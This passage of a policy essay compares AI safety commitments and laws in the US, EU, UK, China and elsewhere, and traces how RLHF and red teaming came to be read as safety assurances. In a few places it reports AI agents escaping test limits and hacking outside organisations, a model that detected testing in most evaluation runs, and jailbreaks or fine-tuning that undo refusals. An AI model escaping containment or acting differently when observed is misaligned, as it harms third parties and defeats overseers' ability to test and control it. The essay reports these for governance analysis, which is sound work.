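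The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored 13 per cent, although it had had only five months. The average for the red-teaming commitment was 35 per cent, and the details are more revealing than the average:

| What the company had promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
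|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 |
| External red teaming | 8 |
| Red teaming of every risk area on the list | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |
| Publishing the results of adversarial testing | 5 |
| Sharing non-public safety information with the government | 2 (Anthropic and OpenAI) |

Amazon is a clear example of the difference between reporting an activity and providing evidence. It reported using human and automated red teaming, inside and outside the company, but did not disclose what the testers found. Wang and colleagues gave it no point for publishing results.

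A company could also earn a point for external red teaming without doing much work. Stability AI, which makes image generators, earned one by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event. OpenAI also earned a point, which counts the same. The study acknowledges that yes-or-no scoring loses this kind of information.

Some of the other scores need careful interpretation. The commitment on watermarking audio and images has the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. Anthropic received four of its 24 points that way. For protecting model weights, the average is 17 per cent in the study's summary but 23 per cent in its results, because Palantir has no points in one place and full marks in another. Both figures are low, but companies have good reason to keep quiet about security.

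A zero generally means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was mainly a promise to publish, so some companies may have done far more than they disclosed. OpenAI's 83 per cent measures the public evidence that it kept its commitments, not the safety of its models. It got full marks for red teaming because it described suitable exercises, regardless of how many serious flaws its testers found. The scores also stop at the end of 2024, and OpenAI, at least, has published much more since then, including its system card for Astra.

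The two scorers initially disagreed in about a quarter of cases, which Wang and colleagues partly blame on the commitments' vague wording. They ask, for example, how much red teaming the White House wanted, which the text doesn't specify. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. They also want companies to report afterwards on what they did differently because of the commitments. Without such reports, it is hard to know whether the 2023 commitments changed anyone's behaviour or just described what the leading companies were already doing.

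### Risk thresholds in Seoul

The G7 group of rich democracies published its Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Wang and colleagues count 11 commitments, on subjects including risk management, data protection and transparency reports, and note that companies haven't signed the code the way they signed the White House text. The code asks developers to test their systems, using red teaming among other methods, and to deal with the risks they find. It presents safety as the aim of this work but doesn't specify what result would count as safe.

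The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more demanding than the White House commitments. Nine of the sixteen signatories had also signed the earlier commitments. The others included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China.

The main advance is the risk threshold. Each company committed to deciding beforehand how severe a risk would have to be to become intolerable without adequate safeguards, assessing its models against that threshold, and explaining how it would keep them below it. If safeguards could not keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it.

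A hypothetical threshold might be that a model must not enable someone with no training in chemistry to make a nerve agent. A company that released a model above that threshold would break its promise, however many experts had tested it. Fairly modest testing would be enough to keep this part of the promise if the company correctly judged that its model was below the threshold. The Seoul text is therefore much closer to an outcome requirement than the White House commitments, which stated no consequence for a bad test result.

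The companies still choose the threshold and the tests, and they usually judge the result, so two companies could both keep their commitments while accepting very different risks. A company could also set its threshold so vaguely that nobody outside the company could tell when a model had crossed it. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a model may seem to be below it only because the red team missed something.

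The Seoul text accepts a company's judgement that the remaining risk is below a limit the company has set, rather than treating red teaming as proof of safety. That judgement can be good evidence if the company publishes the limit and the reasoning.

### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), does not contain the word "safety". It is mostly about defending computer systems. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking AI models on advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

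Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose which partners get early access, which would give operators of critical infrastructure time to strengthen their defences. The order rules out using this section to create any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

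The arrangement applies only to models that score high enough on the benchmark to be considered powerful enough to deserve attention, so a low score doesn't show that a model is safe. The risk is that a company or journalist will describe a model below the threshold as cleared by the government. Such a model might still help someone make a poison, because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It might also be better at hacking than its score suggests if the testers failed to bring out its full ability. The public would have little means of checking because the benchmark is classified.

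Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the 30 days as a "government-managed pre-release review window". "Review" is slightly too strong, because section 3 provides for access but doesn't require a verdict or specify what happens after a bad result. The firm is right that this was the Trump administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

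Trump's order could produce better evidence than Biden's, but about fewer risks. Biden's order required companies to report results from their own tests for several risks. Under Trump's order, the government sets the benchmark and may get to examine the model itself, but only for hacking and only if the developer agrees.

The fact sheet again makes a bigger claim than the order, though this time the change is small. The order refers to deploying "the best and most secure technology", while the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has "the best and safest tech". A model can be secure against theft and tampering and still give dangerous medical advice, so "safest" covers much that nothing in the order would measure.

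### The Manchester Compact

The British government has proposed an international agreement that it calls the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026 and wants to agree it during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
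- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on openness and independent checks describe processes, while the other two describe very ambitious outcomes without offering any test or method as proof that anyone has achieved them. Leaving this out was sensible, given what Burnham's advisers had just told him.

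The AI Security Institute (2026), or UK AISI, had written to Burnham the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders told him there was no known method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques could keep more capable systems safe. Faisal also reports that when the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, which makes good behaviour in such tests hard to interpret.

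The first guardrail therefore calls for something that the government's experts say nobody can yet ensure. That is fine as a goal for research and negotiation. But if the final compact had countries or companies declare that their AI already "does what we want", the declaration would be a false assurance on a much larger scale than one in a fact sheet.

The British handled the caveats better than the White House had in 2023. Burnham's office published the institute's letter about ten minutes after the announcement, and had said in the announcement that the letter was coming. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries "to help ensure the safety of frontier AI models", keeping the word "help" rather than promising that the expertise would ensure safety.

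The independent checks are the part most likely to produce evidence, but Britain has little power to carry them out. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can't legally compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, so a developer could withhold the model that most needs checking.

Members of Parliament had been pressing the government on this for months. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The committee chair Chi Onwurah responded that September in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident ministers were that developers' tests before release were robust enough. The Business, Innovation,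 Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published twelve days before Burnham's announcement, lists gaps in British regulation that include legal powers to get access to models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop.

The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Those details should show whether the experts would only have a right to inspect or developers would also have to act on what the experts find.

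## Statutes, codes of practice and company safety frameworks

A developer that red-teamed its model, found a serious danger and released the model unchanged would break Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, and probably the accompanying Code of Practice. In California, the same developer would be liable mainly if the release violated its own published safety framework. China's standard is the only one of these texts with numerical pass marks, and a service can meet them while giving unacceptable answers to a tenth of the test questions. European and American rules rely heavily on frameworks that companies write for themselves, which contain little evidence that the safeguards they list are good enough.

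### Article 55 of the AI Act

Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's order. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, makes testing and risk mitigation separate requirements. Point (a) requires developers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Point (b) requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

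Under point (a) alone, a developer could probably test the model, file the results and release it without acting on them. But the testing must be done "with a view to identifying and mitigating" the risks, so a developer that never intended to act on the results might not comply. Point (b) removes most of the doubt because it requires mitigation, so a developer that found a serious systemic risk and did nothing about it would not comply.

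The drafters therefore named a testing method without treating it as sufficient. But mitigating a risk only means reducing it, and Article 55 doesn't specify by how much. A developer that lowered the chance of a disaster from 10 per cent to 9 would have mitigated the risk.

### What the Code requires before release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills much of that gap. It is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, with only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

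Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations. One is "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses". Others include filtering the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. The list also has "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour", which nobody yet has for a large language model. A hurried reader might conclude that refusal training and quantitative guarantees are interchangeable.

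The list is only illustrative, though, and a developer doesn't comply just by picking something from it. Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Researchers have most often undone refusal training in these two ways. If a hundred harmless training examples can remove a model's refusals and customers are free to fine-tune it, refusal training alone should not satisfy the measure.

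Before release, a signatory also has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it defines measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do and justifies how using them ensures that the risks are acceptable. It then applies the tiers with a safety margin, which has to allow for tests that understated the model's ability, later improvements in capability, and people getting round the safeguards.

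Suppose a tier begins when a model gives a novice a workable plan for a chemical weapon in at least 5 per cent of attempts, and testers measure 3 per cent. If skilled users have later achieved twice the rate measured in similar tests, the developer should plan for 6 per cent and treat the model as having reached the tier. Without this margin, the developer would treat the model as below the tier.

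Measure 4.2 then allows signatories to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add mitigations and assess it again. This is much stronger than a duty to test. It is also stronger than the Seoul commitments, which have a similar rule about thresholds, because a signatory must justify its decision to a regulator.

The justification goes into a Model Report. Several of its required contents would have improved the claims that Congress heard in 2023:

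- The developer gives a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that case "would no longer hold".
- It describes every safety mitigation, how each one meets the robustness requirement, and its limitations. The drafters' example of a limitation is that training on bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to spot.
- It provides all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
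- It compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

The Code also addresses tests that were run on an earlier version of a model. If a deliberate change to a model seriously undermines the case for accepting its risks, the developer must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

A signatory that ran an excellent red-teaming exercise but ignored the results would not have complied. One with lax criteria might still comply, because it chooses the tiers and judges the outcome itself, and its risk estimates can be as loose as "moderate". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, doesn't approve anything in advance. It normally receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer has sent an interim version. Officials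 can use the words "appropriate" and "justify" to challenge a signatory's decisions, but people would usually be using the model by then.

Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer treat a new model more lightly if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". For instance, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the new model after release. A model can qualify as the reference without a full assessment under the Code if it went on the market before the chapter was published, and the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. These conditions are sensible enough for a weak old model, but they don't establish that it is safe.

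### What signing brings, and who checks

Article 55 allows developers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Developers that comply with a harmonised standard are legally presumed to meet the obligations it covers, but the article doesn't extend that presumption to codes of practice. A company that signs a code must therefore still show that it meets its obligations.

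A company that doesn't sign has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) confirms that developers may do this. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signing has other benefits too. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office planned to work closely with developers during the first year, particularly those that followed the Code. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101 of the Act, it also takes into account commitments made in a code.

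WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, getting access to models to evaluate them, requiring developers to reduce risks, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a proposed delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not directly affect these powers.

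The Office is small for its job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. The Office also has outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It has some expertise in strong safety guarantees, since its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

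The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

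In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that, according to Euronews, the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission's questions to developers of the most advanced models include whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of. Because this question is about a result, a developer can't answer it properly by reporting that it carried out tests, particularly if the model escaped from one of them.

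Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Article 55(1)(b) seems to support the opposite reading, since it lists "development" among the sources of risk that a developer has to mitigate. If the lawyers are right, the Act requires companies to test their models adversarially but may not cover damage the model does during the test. Up to early December 2026, the enforcement these reports describe consists of questions, not penalties.

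### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, applies mitigations and uses outside evaluators. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

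SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, but it sets no level of risk above which a company may not release a model. Whether the imaginary developer at the start of this section broke the law therefore depends on what its framework promised. If the framework said "we will not release a model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons", the release would be a violation. If it said "we will assess whether our models give such help", the developer would have complied by doing the assessment, whatever the result.

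Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that fines reach $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could discourage companies from making precise promises, because a vague framework is harder to violate. A company can also rewrite its framework, although it has to publish material changes and a justification within 30 days.

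A realistic worry is that companies will rewrite their safety frameworks when a model gets close to a threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 omitted them. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The draft was never binding, and this happened before SB 53 took effect, but the case still shows how little a promise constrains a company that can change it.

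One rule in SB 53 applies directly to false assurances. A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent because experts red-teamed it, while its own records show that the experts got a recipe. The announcement could break the law even if the red teaming was exemplary. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest overclaim based on a weak test might be allowed. The rule also covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would not cover a company's exaggerated claims about how reliably its chatbot gives drug doses, though other laws might.

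*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to check. On this view, the law is a way to gather evidence for later policy, and it would be unfair to criticise it for failing to certify models. How much evidence it gathers will depend on decisions California still has to make, such as how detailed the frameworks must be.

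New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This required a safe outcome, though a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act closer to California's. The imaginary developer would have broken the earlier version whatever it had promised in its framework. Under the amended version, as in California,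 whether it has broken the law depends mostly on its framework.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit can check whether a company followed its framework or whether the framework was adequate. Anthropic's May 2025 framework already provided for outside reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass such a review every year while its models became more dangerous.

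### Singapore: a practice that can help

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), by the AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary guidance. It lists RLHF as a safety practice in model development that can guide a model towards safer output that better matches human preferences and values.

The words "can" and "safer" are well chosen. The sentence would be true of a model whose rate of harmful answers fell from 20 per cent to 5, and it doesn't imply that 5 per cent is acceptable. In the chapter on research, the drafters add that even RLHF has limitations and that current techniques do not deal with every risk.

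A developer that used RLHF and got a poor result would still have followed that piece of advice. It would have done less well on the rest of the framework, which also recommends disclosing evaluation results, known risks and limitations. The guidance is voluntary, so following it isn't legal compliance. The danger is that a company will quote the sentence about RLHF in its marketing and leave out the chapter on research.

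### Pass marks in China

China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, known as TC260-003, takes the opposite approach. A national standards committee issued it in February 2024 for companies offering chatbots and similar services to the public. It lists 31 risks and sets minimum sizes for the tests and minimum scores for passing them:

| What the provider tests | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
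|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Similar rules apply to training data. For example, reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96 per cent have to be acceptable. A later national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and still uses question banks and pass rates. The "T" means it is recommended, not compulsory.

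A provider that ran the tests but scored 85 per cent would fail the standard, which makes this an outcome requirement. Western rules could usefully copy its limit on unnecessary refusals, which prevents a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

What a pass certifies is more modest. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and pass. Random sampling adds some further uncertainty, which the binomial distribution can quantify. If p is the true share of unacceptable answers across a large question bank, the chance of passing is the chance of at most 100 failures in 1,000 draws:

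| True share of unacceptable answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 12% | 3% |

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to distinguish reliably between rates of 8 and 12 per cent unacceptable answers. The provider of a service that barely passes can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 12 per cent of its answers to questions like those in the bank are unacceptable. A million such questions could therefore produce nearly 120,000 bad answers. Ordinary users ask far fewer questions of this kind, so the rate in normal use should be much lower, but the test doesn't measure it.

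The chance of passing also rises if a provider can try again. A provider whose chatbot has a true rate of 11 per cent has about one chance in six of passing with a single sample. If it drew five fresh samples and submitted the best, its chance would be about 60 per cent without any change to the chatbot.

A chatbot can pass on its overall average even if it fails every question on one subject. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks, mostly concerning political content and discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others, including harm to people's physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000, those 20 health questions make up 1 per cent, so about 10 of them would be in a sample of 1,000. Getting them all wrong would use up only a tenth of the permitted failures. A chatbot that failed all 150 questions on three of the better-covered risks would have about 75 failures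 in the sample, and would almost certainly still pass if it did well on everything else.

Providers can also build the question bank and run the assessment themselves. No one can tell from the pass rate whether a provider trained its model on the same questions. In the general provisions, the drafters urge providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including AI that deceives people or copies itself and the misuse of models to make biological weapons, but the pass marks don't measure those.

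The Chinese standard nevertheless has the four parts of a guarantee: a property (acceptable answers on 31 listed risks), conditions (questions like those in the bank), a strength (90 per cent) and a basis (a random sample). The guarantee is weak, but readers can work out how weak, which they could not do with Altman's 99 per cent.

### What companies put in their frameworks

The EU's Code and SB 53 both leave much of the substance to the companies' own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, divided into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion,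 where 25 per cent means the company addressed the point partially and 50 per cent moderately. Two others reviewed all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A framework that combined the best answer any company gave to each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve substantially just by copying each other.

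The criteria on evidence and assumptions matter most here, and the scores on them are particularly poor:

| What the framework should contain | Best score | The others |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse | 10% | None higher |
| Proof that those safeguards meet their thresholds | 25%, shared by six companies | Lower |
| Outside verification of those safeguards | 25% (OpenAI and G42) | 10% or less |
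| Evidence that measures against loss of control are sufficient | 50% (OpenAI) | Almost all 10% or less |
| The assumptions those measures depend on | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Ten companies at 10% or less |

No company had committed to a figure such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent or a refusal rate above 99 per cent, whereas the Chinese standard does set such a figure, though a lenient one. Companies more often wrote about "meaningful uplift" or reducing risk to "moderate levels" without defining the terms. OpenAI received 50 per cent for evidence on loss of control because it described what its measures ought to achieve, for instance that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Stelling and colleagues point out that these are goals rather than measurable thresholds.

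Some frameworks also let companies relax their limits. Anthropic's allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed equally dangerous capabilities without them, because the additional risk from Anthropic would then be small. This is a reasonable way to assess one company's contribution, but it gives the public much less assurance, since the total risk could be high even if every company correctly described its own share as small.

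The benchmark behind these percentages is deliberately demanding, and the researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They judged only what the frameworks contained, so a company gets no credit for detailed test results published in its system cards. This is one reason why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although other rankings put Meta well behind. A badly designed commitment could still earn a high score. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, though the study discloses this. The scores apply to the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

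None of this makes the frameworks good evidence of safety. Even a company with excellent system cards needs a framework that commits it in advance to what counts as good enough, and the frameworks usually lacked that commitment.

### Alignment training at Amazon

Amazon scored 18 per cent overall, the median, but its scores varied widely between kinds of safeguard. It scored 74 per cent, the highest of any company, for protecting its models from theft. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards. Amazon also scored highest, with 50 per cent, for proof that such measures work, because it verifies some of them with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software.

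Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) is much less detailed about safeguards on the model's behaviour. It lists "alignment training" among its safeguards, with supervised fine-tuning and learning from human feedback as the techniques. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon listed measures such as refusing harmful requests and monitoring output without specifying which applied at which level of capability. Amazon did commit to evaluating models again with the safeguards in place, which earned it the joint top score for proof, though that score was only 25 per cent.

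Of the twelve companies, only Google DeepMind explicitly recognised that measures against loss of control depend on assumptions, and it did not state the assumptions behind particular measures. Alignment training would be sufficient against misuse only if dangerous requests resembled those in the training data closely enough for the refusals to carry over, customers could not fine-tune the refusals away, and known jailbreaks failed. For each of these conditions, researchers have found models that do not meet it.

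Amazon could fairly reply that it doesn't rely on alignment training alone, but combining safeguards introduces another assumption, that they fail independently. Suppose the training stops 95 per cent of attacks and an output filter, tested separately, also stops 95 per cent. If the two fail independently, only 1 attack in 400 gets past both. If attacks that get past the training also tend to get past the filter, for example because the attacker has told the model to write its answer in code, the figure could be close to 1 in 20. A framework that lists both safeguards without stating this assumption is compatible with either figure.

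## How methods came to be read as assurances

Human feedback training probably came to sound like an assurance mainly because of the words developers used to describe it. Red teaming already had a reputation from computer security, and politicians who wanted safe AI had few other methods to choose from. Yet almost none of the rules discussed so far exempts or approves a developer merely for using a method, which is good evidence that the drafters understood the methods' limits.

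### From backflips to "safety training"

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach AI agents tasks whose goals are hard to write down, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which was better, and trained a reward model on the answers. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They judged success by scores on games and robotics tasks and by watching the results, and did not measure safety.

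Safety was part of the motivation from the start, however, and not a label that companies later added to a neutral engineering method. Christiano and colleagues wrote that communicating people's real objectives to agents would be a significant step towards addressing worries about misaligned AI. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) began "One step towards building safe AI systems". DeepMind (2017), its partner in the research, put more stress on systems that non-experts could teach. But in 2017 safety was a distant aim of the research, and the backflipping robot was not a commercial product.

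In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, its first use of alignment research in a product. Ouyang and colleagues called the training "aligning", meaning that it fitted the model to what users intended. These users were mostly customers with ordinary tasks. Of the prompts for the reward model, 45.6 per cent were requests to generate text and 11.2 per cent were for brainstorming. According to a footnote, companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but they do so to serve a particular use rather than to advance alignment. The training therefore counted as "alignment" partly because of the researchers' purpose, which a customer can't see in the product.

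A model aligned in this sense could be less safe. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues thought was perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), presented human feedback training as a way to make models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". InstructGPT did make up fewer facts than GPT-3 and was somewhat less toxic. According to a footnote, it did not improve significantly on sexual or violent content, denigrating protected groups or encouraging abuse, where both models had equally low rates. OpenAI also wrote that its models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe". On the same day, in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*,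 Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune that the company had announced significant progress on the difficulty of making sure AI does what humans want, which is a much bigger problem than getting contractors to prefer one model's answers.

In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* described human feedback as the company's "main technique for aligning our deployed language models". The same post said that InstructGPT did not reliably refuse harmful tasks, and that OpenAI did not expect the technique to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities).

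The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the plainest safety claim, that human feedback training "makes our models significantly safer". The training had changed along with the wording. In 2022 OpenAI had let InstructGPT produce harmful output if a user asked for it. For GPT-4, the company added a classifier that rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. "Safer" fairly described a model trained that way, and OpenAI warned in the report's next sentence that the models were still brittle.

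Other developers' documents used similar labels. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) has neighbouring sections headed "Safety Fine-Tuning", "Red Teaming" and "Safety Evaluation". OpenAI called a new method "a safety-training approach" in its GPT-5 system card. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method, has "Safety Training" in its subtitle and warns that training focused on refusals can be brittle when users hide what they want.

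*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory behind language models, has a chapter on the "Alignment Stage", a step in making a model. It describes current methods as "empirically effective but theoretically fragile". If alignment is a production step, the word "aligned" becomes ambiguous, just as a "treated" patient may or may not be cured. Engineers can use it for a model that has gone through the step, while an official may take it to mean that the model now has the right goals.

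Another question is what a model is aligned with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. It also cites a distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A chatbot that helps a gambler place a larger bet has followed an instruction and perhaps satisfied a preference, but it has probably harmed the gambler's interests. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that researchers on "value alignment" rarely define values, and in practice fit a reward function to preferences.

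Commercial use has since widened the gap between the name and the method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that industry now uses the method for many more goals than the alignment concerns that inspired it, with a current focus on preferences for style and performance. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had done more human feedback training when that training had only improved its chatbot's writing.

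The dated record supports vocabulary as one reason methods came to be read as assurances, but only in policy texts that name this kind of training, such as the 2023 testimony and Singapore's framework. The White House commitments depended mainly on testing. Developers included caveats with their claims at almost every step, but the names of the methods are much easier to repeat than the caveats.

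### What a red team does in computer security

*Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) links the military origin of red teaming to the standard symbols on army maps. The US National Security Agency adopted the idea in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. Besides attacking software, security red teams may now send staff fake emails, try to walk into a building, or test whether the defenders notice an intrusion.

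The term *red team* was borrowed from security, where it did not originally imply that the system being tested was secure. NIST's security glossary defines a red team as a group of people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation's defences. Their aim is to improve those defences by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works against one. If a bank's red team reaches the customer records, the exercise has been useful, but it is not evidence that the bank is secure.

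The definition in President Biden's executive order was much broader. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy compared it with traditional security usage soon after the order came out:

| Element of security red teaming | In the order's definition |
|---|---|
| An organised search for weaknesses | Kept |
| Imitating an adversary | Common but optional |
| An organisation's defences as the target | Replaced by an AI system |
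| Security flaws as the thing to find | Widened to include discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and "limitations" |

Geiger and Chopra concluded that the order used "red teaming" as an umbrella term for potentially many kinds of tests, arguably including automated scanning and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They supported red teaming but warned against emphasising it at the expense of other safeguards. They wanted testing to be part of a programme that also included risk assessment and incident response plans.

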